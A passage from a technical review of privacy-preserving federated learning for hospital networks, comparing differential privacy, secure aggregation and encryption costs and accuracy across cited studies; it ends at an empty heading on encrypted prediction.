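### HIV risk prediction in 13 cities

In a study published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues used survey data and HIV test results from men who have sex with men in 13 cities, treating each city as a client. After they removed some HIV-negative participants to balance the data, each city had 59 to 127 people for training. The model had 9,857 parameters and trained for 30 rounds, with three passes through the data in each. The privacy guarantee was patient-level, with δ = 0.00001.

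Masking, aggregation and encryption took 33.9 milliseconds per round for all 13 cities together, including 28.6 milliseconds for masking. The total over the whole run was about one second. Each update was about 39 KB, so uploading one at 1 MB per second would take slightly longer than all the cryptography in a round. The cryptography was timed in one process on one core, without key agreement, dropout recovery or network delays. The model was also tiny. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 11 million parameters would take about 38 seconds per round.

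This overhead is the same at every privacy level, but accuracy varies. Rahman and colleagues chose four noise multipliers that a common rule of thumb links to ε values of 1 to 8. When they calculated ε for each city separately, the highest values ranged from 22 to 224. They then increased the noise to lower the highest city's ε to targets of 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The table reports AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random HIV-positive person above a random HIV-negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the maximum possible success of a membership inference attack, measured as the share of training participants it correctly identifies minus the share of non-participants it wrongly flags.

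| Noise multiplier | Intended ε | Actual ε, worst city | AUROC | Limit on membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 224.1 | 0.650 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 92.9 | 0.650 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 47.2 | 0.647 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 22.1 | 0.629 | 1.00 |
| 4.4 | 8 | 8 | 0.553 | 0.9993 |
| 7.9 | 4 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.96 |
| 14.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.515 | 0.76 |
| 27.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.523 | 0.46 |

The limit is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 8, which Rahman and colleagues describe as a meaningful budget, their formula rules out almost nothing in the worst case. At ε = 1 the limit is useful, but the model's accuracy is close to that of random guessing.

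Even ε = 8 removed the benefit of training a shared model. The shared model had an AUROC of 0.553, about the same as the average of 0.565 for models that each city trained on its own data. The results at ε = 8 were also unstable, with the model identifying between 12% and 73% of HIV-positive people across five runs.

A membership inference attack performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.559 against an unprotected model and 0.485 against the private model with a noise multiplier of 0.8. The attack was simple, so this result is weak evidence of how a stronger attack would perform.

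#### Why the budgets were so high

The smallest city, Bucharest, had 59 participants. With batches of about 32, each person had a 50% chance of being in any given batch, so random sampling gave little extra protection. In a larger group, each batch contains a much smaller share of the records. Rahman and colleagues calculated how the budget would change with the number of participants, using a noise multiplier of 0.8 and the same number of passes:

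| Participants at one client | Training steps | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 180 | 92.9 |
| 127 | 360 | 66.1 |
| 500 | 1,440 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,880 | 20.4 |
| 10,000 | 28,170 | 5.2 |

A client with 10,000 records would take more steps and so need more computing time, but the same noise would give it a much stronger guarantee. Combining small clients has a similar effect. When Rahman and colleagues merged the 13 cities into five groups, the worst ε fell from 92.9 to 53.4 and the AUROC stayed at about 0.65. In practice, the cities in each group would have to pool their records, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

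Stopping after 20 rounds instead of 30 would also have saved a third of the training time and about a quarter of the privacy budget. At a noise multiplier of 0.8, the AUROC was 0.643 after 20 rounds, 0.648 after 30 and 0.650 after 50. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but ε rose from 70.3 to 92.9 and then to 134.7.

A poorly chosen learning rate can also reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to check it before blaming the noise. In the first version of the study, all the private models had an AUROC of about 0.53, and so did a model with clipping but no noise. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2 brought the AUROC to about 0.65 at the weaker privacy levels, without changing the calculated ε. But choosing the learning rate took additional training runs on the participants' data, and the reported privacy budgets don't include those runs.

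#### Sharing the noise between cities

The study's budgets count only the noise that each city adds for itself. Secure aggregation was optional, and it hid the updates but didn't reduce the noise each city needed. If Heikkilä's analysis applied here, the noise from all 13 cities would count towards the guarantee. With a noise multiplier of 1.2 per city, the combined noise would be √13 × 1.2, or about 4.3. That is close to the 4.4 the worst city needs for ε = 8, yet the AUROC with a multiplier of 1.2 was 0.647 instead of 0.553.

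This estimate is rough because the cities took different numbers of steps and the server gave larger cities more weight. The cities would also need a complete secure aggregation protocol instead of a simulation, and each city would have to trust the others not to subtract their own noise.

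## Measurements from hospital networks

Masking takes little computation in a hospital network with only a few clients, but a small network also has fewer records, so the noise added for differential privacy affects the model more. Few studies have measured both protections together on medical data, and many of the "hospitals" in them are partitions of one dataset on one computer.

### How hospitals differ from phones

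A hospital network usually has between three and a few dozen members, each with far more data than a phone. The hospitals' machines stay on during training, so dropouts are rare, but losing a hospital matters more than losing a phone. If each of eight hospitals is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is offline about 8% of the time.

Hospitals have faster connections than phones, but their machines are harder to reach from outside. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, point out that opening a port in a hospital's firewall would usually break its security policy. SecAgg can work under this restriction because clients send all their messages through the server. Additive sharing is harder to set up if several hospitals run the servers, since each server has to accept messages from outside.

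Hospitals also have a legal reason to hide their updates. Späth, Sewald and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Survival Support Vector Machines for Cross-Institutional Time-To-Event Analysis*, note that even a locally trained model can count as personal data under European law. Secure aggregation may therefore help a project get approval even without added noise. Regulation also affects the choice of threat model. Fang and colleagues assume hospitals are honest but curious, partly because strict rules and professional ethics bind them.

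Clipping each record protects a patient only if the patient has a single record in the training data, and a hospital patient may have many. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of hospital deaths by keeping only each patient's most recent visit. In their study of pancreas tissue, however, each record is a cell, and a donor normally supplies many cells. The stated ε limits what the model reveals about one cell, so the guarantee for a donor is much weaker.

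### PriMIA: both protections on chest X-rays

PriMIA is an open-source framework that combines DP with secure aggregation for medical images. Kaissis and Ziller published it with colleagues in 2021, so its timings reflect older software. Three data owners used it to train a network with 11.1 million parameters to classify children's chest X-rays. With both protections, training took about three times as long as with neither.

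The time for one batch, in seconds, followed the line

t = 0.57w + 2.61,

where w is the number of workers, the machines that train on the owners' data. With three workers this gives 4.32 seconds, of which 1.71 depend on the number of workers. With ten it gives 8.31 seconds, so the time would nearly double.

The figure for ten workers is a linear extrapolation from a case study with three data owners, so it leaves out any overhead that grows with the number of pairs. If every worker sent a share to every other worker, three workers would exchange 6 shares and ten would exchange 90. A larger network is also more likely to include a slow connection that delays the others. The formula is useful for estimating the effect of adding a fourth or fifth hospital, but a network of thirty should run its own test.

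Kaissis and Ziller report that the resulting model classified X-rays about as well as models trained locally without protection. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to noise. The privacy budget of ε = 6 gives fairly weak protection. Under the differential privacy bound on distinguishing two datasets, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% must miss at least 60% of the people in the data. Above a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, this bound sets no limit.

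PriMIA uses local DP, so secure aggregation hides the updates but doesn't reduce the noise. With equal batches, the noise in the sum is about 1.7 times as large as under distributed DP for three hospitals, and about 2.8 times as large for eight.

### DeCaPH: secure aggregation after every step

DeCaPH shares the noise between hospitals. Fang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 40,114 visits to eight Ontario hospitals, on pancreas cells from five studies, and on chest X-rays from three collections. In each training step, hospital h adds noise with variance

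(B_h / B) · (σC)²

to its sum of clipped gradients. B_h is the number of records the hospital drew for that step, and B is the total for all hospitals. A hospital that supplies 20 of 100 records therefore adds a fifth of the variance. The variances add up to (σC)², the same as if one hospital held all the data.

This rule is risky when one hospital is much larger than the others, because each hospital knows the noise it added. A hospital that supplied 60% of the records could subtract its own contribution, leaving the others' data protected by noise of only 0.63σC. With eight equal hospitals, the remaining noise would be 0.94σC. DeCaPH doesn't add extra noise to compensate, so a network with hospitals of unequal size should do so.

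Each step requires two secure aggregations, one for the number of records and one for the gradients. The first sums one number per hospital, so nearly all of its time is network delay. If SecAgg's four stages each take 50 milliseconds, the two aggregations add 0.4 seconds to a step, or about seven minutes over 1,000 steps. The hospitals could avoid the first aggregation by dividing by the expected batch size, as standard DP-SGD does, and setting each hospital's share of the noise in advance from the size of its dataset.

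#### How much data the hospitals would send

Fang and colleagues found that SecAgg added no significant computation in any of the three tasks. They acknowledge that aggregating at every step adds a relatively large amount of communication, but they expect hospitals to have enough bandwidth. The table gives a rough estimate of how much is needed, based on the network architectures they describe. It assumes four bytes per parameter and leaves out keys, shares and padding.

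| Task | Sites | ε | Parameters | Upload per site and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 8 | 2 | 167,000 | 0.7 MB |
| Pancreas cell types | 5 | 5.6 | 15.7 million | 63 MB |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 0.62 | about 7 million | 28 MB |

The model for hospital deaths would be easy to train this way, since each upload takes less than a tenth of a second at 10 MB per second. The pancreas model requires much larger transfers. DeCaPH has no permanent server, so a randomly chosen hospital leads each step and collects the updates. With five sites, the leader would receive a total of 250 MB from the other four and send about as much back. If its connection carries 10 MB per second in each direction, this takes 50 seconds per step, or about 14 hours for 1,000 steps. Changing the leader spreads the work among the hospitals, but each step still has to wait for the leader's connection.

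A rotating leader also causes problems with firewalls, because every hospital has to be reachable when its turn comes. A relay outside the hospitals could pass the messages on, though the network would then depend on a central service again.

#### Accuracy compared with PriMIA

Pfohl, Dai and Heller found that strong privacy was much harder to achieve in federated training across 31 hospitals than in centralised training (*Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records*, 2019). One likely reason is the extra noise that local DP adds, which distributed DP avoids.

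In predicting hospital deaths at ε = 2, DeCaPH lost less than 1% on average in every performance measure compared with unprotected federated learning. On chest X-rays at ε = 0.62, it lost at most 3.2%. Fang and colleagues had already trained the X-ray model on X-rays from another collection, and the loss was larger when they started from a network trained on everyday photographs. In all three tasks, DeCaPH did better than PriMIA at the same nominal ε.

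Some of this advantage comes from how DeCaPH draws its batches. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 records, another has 10,000, and both use batches of 50. Each record has a 5% chance of being drawn at the smaller hospital and a 0.5% chance at the larger one, so the smaller hospital exhausts its privacy budget much sooner. Fang and colleagues found that usually only one hospital was still training near the end of a PriMIA run, and the model began to forget what it had learned from the others. DeCaPH gives every record the same chance of being drawn. For a total batch of 110, the two hospitals would draw about 10 and 100 records, so both could continue to the end. Comparing DeCaPH with a version of PriMIA that also used equal probabilities would show more clearly how much accuracy comes from sharing the noise.

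The size of the datasets also helps. The Ontario hospitals averaged about 5,000 visits each, while the cities in the HIV study had at most 127 participants.

The privacy guarantee is weakest for the patients who died, because Fang and colleagues balanced the data by copying those patients' records so that each appeared several times. They acknowledge that this weakens the bound. If a record appears three times, the general rule for groups of records triples ε from 2 to 6 and raises δ. The privacy budget also doesn't account for the averages and variances that the hospitals share before training.

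Fang and colleagues also tested a strong membership inference attack. Adding noise lowered the attack's AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing, from 0.620 to 0.521 for hospital deaths, from 0.584 to 0.522 for pancreas cells, and from 0.537 to 0.500 for X-rays. They trained the protected models for these tests separately, with an ε of 9 for the first two tasks and 1 for the X-rays. The noise removed most of the attack's advantage over guessing even at ε = 9, where the formal guarantee is weak.

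### Encrypting only the aggregation step

Some hospital studies measure how much computation encryption takes without differential privacy. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. A simple code that replaces each number n with 2ⁿ shows the principle. It turns 3 into 8 and 5 into 32. Multiplying 8 by 32 gives 256, or 2⁸, which is the code for 3 + 5, found without decoding 3 or 5. Unlike this code, real schemes also keep the numbers secret.

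In *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* (2024), Truhn, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues encrypted model updates only after each round of local training. Encryption, decryption and aggregation took less than 1% of the computing time for a model that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans, and less than 5% for a model that detects a genetic marker in slides of bowel cancer. In both tasks, accuracy with encryption did not differ significantly from accuracy with ordinary federated learning.

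Truhn and colleagues attribute the difference between the two percentages to model size. Encryption time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while training time in their setup grew faster. The type of network probably matters at least as much. The MRI network slides its filters across a scan of about two million points, so it uses each parameter many times per patient. The slide model is a small, mostly fully connected network trained on features extracted by another network. The pancreas model in DeCaPH has over 15 million parameters but is also fully connected, so encryption would take a larger share of its training time than expected from its size alone.

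The low percentages also depend on the hospitals trusting each other. The hospitals hold a decryption key that the server doesn't have, so any one of them could expose everyone's updates by handing it over. In SecAgg, a single colluding hospital can't do that as long as recovery needs shares from several clients. Truhn and colleagues also left out a computationally intensive proof that guards against dishonest participants. Their percentages cover computing time, so hospitals with slow connections would need to measure sending time separately.

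In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) compared differential privacy (DP) and homomorphic encryption as alternatives. They used Swedish registry data on 660,427 people, divided between four counties, to predict heart attacks and heart failure. With encryption, the models performed about as well as with pooled data but took longer to train. DP needed less computation but reduced accuracy, and the reduction was larger for logistic regression than for a small neural network.

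These models had only 11 and 66 parameters, so their encryption times can't be scaled up to a large network. With the settings Sharma and colleagues chose, one encrypted block holds up to 4,096 numbers and is about 0.2 MB. Encryption therefore expands the 11 parameters from 44 bytes to 0.2 MB, which still takes only a fiftieth of a second to send at 10 MB per second. A model with 11.1 million parameters would fill about 2,700 blocks, expanding from 44 MB to roughly 550 MB, and take nearly a minute to send.

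Sharma and colleagues compared the protections separately, so their results also don't show the benefit of using both. Each county added its own noise, as under local DP. If the server could see only the encrypted total, each of the four counties could add less noise, roughly halving the noise in the sum. A combined system could therefore lose less accuracy than they measured.

### Secret sharing with more sites

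Späth and colleagues used additive secret sharing, also without DP, to train models that predict how long patients survive. With n sites, each site splits its numbers into n shares and encrypts each share for a different site. The coordinator passes the shares on, each site adds up the ones it receives, and the coordinator adds the results. This produces n² shares in total, or 9 for three sites and 100 for ten. Since every share is as long as the original data, aggregation slows down sharply as sites join.

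The training method increases the traffic further because every site sends a gradient and a Hessian in each iteration. The Hessian is a table showing how each entry of the gradient changes with each parameter. It has about 121 entries for a breast cancer dataset with 11 features and about four million for a gut bacteria dataset with 1,995 features. At eight bytes per entry, the larger Hessian takes up 32 MB. With five sites, the coordinator would receive about 800 MB of shares per iteration and forward the same amount. Over the maximum of 50 iterations, the total would reach 40 GB in each direction.

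A larger network could limit this by choosing three members to act as servers. Ten sites would then create 30 shares instead of 100, but the secrecy of every update would depend on three members instead of ten.

Secret sharing hardly changed the model. Its parameters differed from those trained on pooled data by at most 0.001.

Späth and colleagues left out DP partly because they expected the noise to reduce accuracy significantly, which is plausible because their datasets had only 150 to 686 patients. They also argue that letting participants query the finished model without limit would void the guarantee. This is wrong for a model trained with DP, because querying it is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the guarantee however many queries are made.

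### A deployment behind hospital firewalls

Babendererde and colleagues trained models across university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a server in Darmstadt. The hospitals opened no ports and instead connected outwards to a relay that forwarded messages to and from the server. The project used public images of breast and bowel cancer and ordinary federated averaging, and relied on keeping data local for privacy. Its times are therefore a useful baseline for a real hospital network without added noise or masks.

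Training took almost 14 hours on the breast cancer images and 2.5 hours on the smaller bowel cancer set. One hospital had an unstable Wi-Fi connection that fell to 30 megabits per second. At that speed, an update of 11.1 million parameters would take about 12 seconds to send. The slow connection also reduced accuracy, which recovered within ten passes through the data.

The table shows the time for one pass through the bowel cancer images.

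| Training | Cases | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cologne alone | 3 | 30.0 |
| Essen alone | 3 | 32.8 |
| Leipzig alone | 6 | 41.2 |
| All cases on one machine | 12 | 90.4 |
| Federated | 12 | 69.6 |

Babendererde and colleagues stress that the federated version was faster than pooling the data because three hospitals worked at the same time. Each federated pass took 69.6 seconds, although the slowest hospital needed only 41.2 seconds for its own work. The other 28.4 seconds, about 41% of the pass, were probably mostly communication and waiting. In the earlier example of five hospitals, masking and the other cryptographic work added about 2 seconds to the upload. If these three hospitals aggregated once per pass, a similar increase would lengthen each pass by about 3%. A better connection for the hospital on Wi-Fi would save more time than a faster cryptographic protocol.

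The breast cancer model reached an average overlap score of more than 0.75 after three hours and 0.764 after almost 14. With DP, stopping after three hours would also have used less of the privacy budget. A run that ends at ε = 5.3 would have reached about 2.3 after three hours, according to the conversion formula for concentrated DP with δ = 0.00001, assuming equally long rounds and the same noise in every round.

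### What simulated hospitals leave out

Vasanthi, Darshne and colleagues (2026), in *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, combined DP with secure aggregation and reported almost no difference in training time, with all settings taking about 970 to 985 seconds. They simulated five hospitals by dividing 5,712 images from a public dataset, so the result is weak evidence about training time in a real hospital network.

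One setting reduced communication by about 60% by freezing some layers of the model. If this saved at most 15 seconds, all communication took at most 25 seconds, or about 2.5% of the run. A simulation that moves updates within a computer's memory would produce this result whether the real connections were fast or slow, unless the researchers added delays or limited the bandwidth.

A simulation can still measure the client's computation. Clipping a separate gradient for every image would normally slow training even on a single computer, so the nearly equal times suggest either that the noise was added to finished updates, which takes little computation, or that something else took up most of the running time. They don't show that patient-level privacy adds no computation.

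Simulations can also understate the share of time spent on cryptography. Suppose five hospitals each train for 60 seconds and then spend 5 seconds on secure aggregation. In a real network they train at the same time, so aggregation takes 5 of 65 seconds, or 7.7%. A computer that simulates them one after another trains for 300 seconds, so the same 5 seconds of aggregation take up only 1.6% of the total.

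The Ontario and Swedish studies used real patient records, but neither involved hospitals that had prepared their data separately. The Ontario records came from a central repository that had already collected them, and the Swedish researchers divided national registry data between counties before sending it to remote machines. The German project had real firewalls and connections but used public images. Together these studies cover most of the difficulties, but none measures DP and secure aggregation on private records that stayed in several hospitals throughout.

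### Keys, failed sites and coordination

Many hospitals have trouble running MPC at all. Borfitz (2024) reports in *'Secret Shares' of Patient Health Data Enable Secure Multiparty Research* on a European project that used it for a cross-border clinical study. Hendrik Ballhausen, a research administrator at LMU University Hospital in Munich, called the method "severely underused" because it takes a lot of computing and few data security experts know it. Even with a faster protocol, a hospital may still need months to find someone who can install and check it.

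Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed the literature on running such systems. They made no measurements of their own, but they list several tasks that timing studies usually leave out:

- Hospitals have to manage cryptographic keys and coordinate the protocol.
- They need rules for whether to continue, wait or start again when a site fails during a round.
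- They have to agree on an acceptable privacy loss, track it during training, and decide what happens when it reaches the limit.
- Every site needs compatible software and has to prepare its data in the same way.

Some of their advice conflicts with the privacy protections. They recommend pausing a hospital that repeatedly sends abnormal updates, but secure aggregation hides each hospital's updates, so the network would need range proofs or checks that each hospital runs on its own update. They also want each hospital to report how well the model performs on its own patients. These reports help detect a model that works badly at one site, but also reveal information about patients that the privacy budget for training doesn't cover. The hospitals could add noise to the reports and count them towards the budget.

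Retraining the model later on the same patients' data uses more of the privacy budget, as extra rounds do. Going back to an earlier version doesn't restore the budget, because the hospitals have already seen the newer one. A network that expects to retrain every few months should therefore set its noise level for all the planned runs before it starts the first.

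## Several levels of aggregation and real-time use

In many health systems, clinics report to a regional hospital, and regional hospitals report to a national centre. Hierarchical federated learning can follow the same structure. Each clinic trains on its own records and sends its update to the regional hospital, which combines the updates and passes one result to the central server. Combining results across regions can help in studying rare diseases, because a single region would often have too few patients. Madduri, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, argue that this structure could bring in small clinics that would share updates only with a local hospital they trust.

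### Combining partial sums

A regional hospital should pass on the sum of its clinics' changes, weighted by number of records, along with the total number of records. Suppose region A has two clinics, one with 100 records and a change of 0.4, the other with 300 records and a change of 0.2. Region B has one clinic with 600 records and a change of 0.1. The weighted sums are 100 and 60, so the central server gets 160/1,000 = 0.16, as it would without regions. Averaging the two regional averages, 0.25 and 0.1, would give 0.175, because region A's 400 records would get the same weight as region B's 600.

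The levels don't have to synchronise equally often. In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), clients take κ₁ training steps between regional aggregations, and the central server combines the regional models after every κ₂ regional aggregations. Liu and colleagues simulated 50 clients under five regional servers, assuming that all clients were equally fast and that communication with the centre took ten times as long as communication within a region. The table shows how long a model took to reach 85% accuracy on handwritten digits, with a central aggregation every 60 steps.

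| κ₁ | κ₂ | Every region has all ten digits | Every region has only five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 386 s | 406 s |
| 30 | 2 | 251 s | 312 s |
| 15 | 4 | 177 s | 219 s |
| 6 | 10 | 98 s | 148 s |

Frequent regional aggregation helped less when data differed between regions, as it would if hospitals in each region served different populations. For a larger image model, frequent regional aggregation cut training time from 30.5 hours to 13.7.

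These times don't include cryptography. In the column where every region has all ten digits, the computing and communication times that Liu and colleagues assumed imply 138 central rounds and 138 regional aggregations for the slowest schedule, compared with 25 central rounds and 250 regional aggregations for the fastest. If secure aggregation added more than about 2.6 seconds to each regional aggregation, the latter schedule would no longer be the fastest.

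Frequent regional aggregation also affects privacy. Clinics must receive the regional model to continue training from it, so the regional sum can't stay secret.

### The saving in masks

In SecAgg, every pair of clients shares a mask, so 100 clinics in one group need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 masks. Ten groups of ten need 45 masks each, or 450 in total, and the ten regional hospitals need another 45 among themselves. The tiered system therefore needs 495 masks, a tenth as many.

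Aggregating by region also speeds up recovery from dropouts. Suppose one clinic drops out in each region and the model has 11 million parameters. Without regions, the server needs about 294 seconds to rebuild the masks, as in the earlier example with 100 phones. With regions, each regional hospital rebuilds 18 masks in about 5 seconds, and all ten hospitals can work at the same time. The central server then removes ten more masks in about 3 seconds.

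### Too little noise in each region

The saving weakens privacy if each regional hospital can read the sum for its own region. Suppose the total needs noise with standard deviation σ, so each of the 100 clinics adds noise with standard deviation σ/10. The noise in the sum for a region of ten clinics then has variance 10 × σ²/100 = σ²/10, so its standard deviation is only about 0.32σ. If σ and the clipping bound are both 1, ε for the round is about 5.3 for the total but about 20 for the regional sum.

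To give every regional sum the full noise, each clinic would have to add 0.32σ instead of 0.1σ. The ten regional variances would then add up to 10σ², and the total would have 3.2 times the planned noise. The noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of groups, so with 100 groups of one clinic each it reaches 10σ, the same as under local DP.

The table compares four ways to place the noise. In the first three rows, the regional hospitals use secure aggregation among themselves, so the central server sees only the total.

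| Noise added by | What a regional hospital sees | Noise in the total | Pairwise masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, 0.1σ each | regional sum with 0.32σ | σ | 495 |
| Clinics, 0.32σ each | regional sum with σ | 3.2σ | 495 |
| Regional hospitals, 0.32σ each | exact regional sum | σ | 495 |
| Clinics, 0.1σ each, with regional sums hidden | nothing readable | σ | up to 4,950 |

If the clinics trust their regional hospital with exact sums, the hospital can add the noise for them, and the network keeps both the accuracy and the reduction in masks. This would suit the affiliated clinics that Madduri and colleagues have in mind.

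Wainakh, Grube and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Privacy via Hierarchical Federated Learning*, suggest that the upper levels may need less secure aggregation, or none, because they handle only combined updates. That would be unsafe when each region's sum carries only its share of the noise, since the central server would see ten sums with noise of only 0.32σ each. Wainakh and colleagues also point out that a central server that can see the regional sums can detect and exclude a region that sends harmful updates.

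### Hierarchical differential privacy

Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, tested a system in which regional servers add the noise. They trained image classifiers for 200 rounds, with 100 clients per round and ten regional servers. They compared this with noise added by the clients and by the central server. These were the final ε values:

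| Dataset | Clients add noise | Regional servers add noise | Central server adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 3.06 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) | 2.48 | 7.48 | 24.80 |

With regional noise, the models were nearly as accurate as with central noise, although ε was about a third as large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

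The lower ε comes from extra noise. Each regional server scales its noise to a group of ten clients, so the combined update contains about 3.2 times as much noise as it would if the central server added it. A central server could add that much noise itself and get an equally private and equally accurate model. The experiment therefore shows that these models tolerated more noise. The benefit of adding noise regionally is that clients don't have to trust the central server.

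The ε values in the table also apply only to someone who sees only the combined total. A central server that receives ten noisy regional updates separately can examine each one, and each has a weaker guarantee of 3.06 or 24.80. To justify the lower figures, the regional servers would need secure aggregation among themselves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured 2 to 30 seconds per round for secure aggregation, depending on model size, but did not time the complete system.

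### Keeping regional sums hidden

If the masks cancel only across the whole network, a regional hospital can add up updates but cannot read the result. Clinics then have to share masks with clinics in other regions. The network again needs 4,950 masks if every pair of clinics shares one, but only 1,000 if each clinic has 20 random partners, as in SecAgg+. The regional hospitals still reduce traffic to the centre, because each forwards one masked sum instead of ten updates.

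Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, calculated how much data such a system must send when clinics and regional hospitals can drop out. In their model, the central server learns only the total and the regional hospitals learn nothing, even if up to T clinics collude with the server or with one regional hospital. The protocol works like this:

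1. Each clinic masks its update and sends it to the regional hospital, which forwards the sum of the masked updates.
2. The regional hospitals report which clinics responded, and the central server sends the complete list back down to the clinics.
3. Each remaining clinic uses keys it received in advance to calculate a short message about the sum of the responding clinics' masks. The regional hospitals forward enough of these messages for the central server to recover that sum and subtract it.

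Suppose each mask consists of two numbers, and across all responding clinics these numbers add up to 30 and 7. One regional hospital forwards 30 + 7 = 37, and another forwards 30 + 4 × 7 = 58. The difference is 21, or three times the second total, so the server can work out both 7 and 30. A regional hospital that learned these totals still couldn't read its own region's sum, because the totals include masks from other regions.

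Li and colleagues prove that this is possible only if more than T clinics are sure to remain. If at least U₀ regions remain with at least V₀ clinics each, the condition is U₀V₀ > T. When it holds, the second message from each regional hospital can be as short as

1 / (U₀ − T/V₀)

times the length of an update, and nearly as short as any protocol allows. With nine regions, eight clinics in each and ten colluders, that is about 13%. For an update of 27.5 MB, the regional hospital would send another 3.5 MB. The theorem and the worked examples disagree about the length of a clinic's second message, but even the larger figure is only 13% of an update here.

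The keys take up much more space, and a trusted third party has to create them and give each clinic a new set every round. If a network of 100 clinics followed the pattern in the examples, each clinic would need about 72 MB of keys per round. In return, the protection doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. The theory doesn't cover DP, but it works well with distributed noise. Since nobody sees a regional sum, each clinic can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1σ, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of exactly σ.

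### How delays add up

The next table shows the estimated time for one round with 100 clinics, an 11-million-parameter model and one dropout per region. The slowest clinic trains for 90 seconds and uploads at 1 MB per second, while regional hospitals upload at 10 MB per second. The cryptographic steps run at the speed of the 2017 prototype.

| Step | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest clinic trains | 90 s | 90 s |
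| Clinic generates masks | 19 s | 2 s |
| Clinic uploads | 27.5 s | 27.5 s |
| Regional hospital removes masks | – | 5 s |
| Regional hospital masks and uploads its sum | – | 5 s |
| Central server removes masks | 294 s | 3 s |
| Total | about 430 s | about 132 s |

The two-level figure applies when regional hospitals can read their own sums. If the sums were hidden using 20 random partners per clinic, the central server would have to rebuild about 270 masks, and the round would take about 205 seconds. In this example, keeping the sums both accurate and hidden would add 73 seconds to each round, but the round would still take half as long as in the one-level system.

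If the central server waits for every region and every region waits for every clinic, late clinics delay the system as often as they would without regions. Suppose a network has 100 clinics in regions of ten, and each clinic is late in 1% of rounds, independently of the others. A given region has a late clinic in about 10% of rounds, but the network has at least one in about 63%. More frequent regional aggregation adds further waits, since each region has to wait for its slowest clinic every time.

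The stages of the protocol also repeat at each level. SecAgg has four stages, and a missing message can hold up any of them. If the system waits up to 30 seconds per stage before giving up on a client, the delay can reach two minutes with one level and four minutes with two. Regional hospitals can avoid part of this delay by exchanging their keys and shares while the clinics are still training.

### Aggregating without waiting

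In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever it has collected a certain number of client updates, such as ten, instead of waiting for a fixed group of clients. Slow hospitals then can't delay fast ones, but differential privacy and secure multi-party computation both become harder to use.

SecAgg's pairwise masks cancel only if both clients' updates enter the same sum. If one hospital's update goes into Monday's batch and its partner's goes into Tuesday's, their shared mask corrupts both batches. Protocols in which each client chooses its own mask are better suited to updates that arrive at different times. In OPA, for example, the committee could add the seeds of whichever clients are in the current batch. Committee members would have to keep their shares of each client's seed until that client's update is used, and the server must never be able to unmask a batch with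 only one client.

Small batches, like regional sums, contain too little noise. To protect a batch of ten, each clinic has to add noise of 0.32σ instead of 0.1σ. The batch average then has noise of σ/10, compared with σ/100 for an average over all the clinics, so more frequent updates are noisier.

Fast hospitals also use up their privacy budget sooner because they contribute to more batches. The network can limit contributions, but fast hospitals would then have to stop early or wait for the others.

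Late updates cause another problem because the client calculated them from an older version of the model. Servers often give such updates less weight, but they can't do this when masks hide the individual updates. Each client then has to find out how old its update is and scale it down before adding noise.

A network could also synchronise clinics within each region and let each region send its sum to the central server when it is ready. A slow clinic then delays only its own region. However, if the server applies each regional sum as it arrives, each sum needs the full noise.

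### What "real time" can mean

A hospital may call a system "real-time" because it makes predictions immediately, because the model keeps learning from new patients, or because an alarm reaches staff quickly. Secure training affects each of these differently.

Combining differential privacy (DP) with secure multi-party computation during training doesn't slow down predictions by a model that a hospital already has. DP noise changes the values of the model's parameters but not their number, so each prediction takes the same number of calculations as it would without protection. A sepsis alarm that uses such a model can respond as quickly as one whose model was trained without protection, though it may be less accurate.

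Continual learning is much more demanding. Madduri and colleagues describe a "learning healthcare system" in which models adapt in real time to new patient data and changing health trends. Every update would take at least one full round, so a system with six-minute rounds couldn't respond to something that happened a minute ago. Each round also uses some of the privacy budget. With a noise multiplier of 10 and a limit of ε = 8, the earlier calculation allowed 209 rounds:

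| Frequency of updates | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|
| Every hour | 9 days |
| Every day | 7 months |
| Every week | 4 years |

Hourly updates for a whole year would require a noise multiplier of about 65.

For patient-level privacy, a hospital can avoid this limit by using each record for only a short time. If the model is updated daily and each patient's data is used for 30 days, that patient's ε stops at about 2.8, and training can continue indefinitely with new patients. Patients who return would use more of their budget, so the hospital has to keep track of them. This doesn't work for client-level privacy, because the same hospital contributes to every update. Madduri and colleagues acknowledge that developers still need ways to choose a suitable budget for medical data of several types.

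### Encrypted prediction

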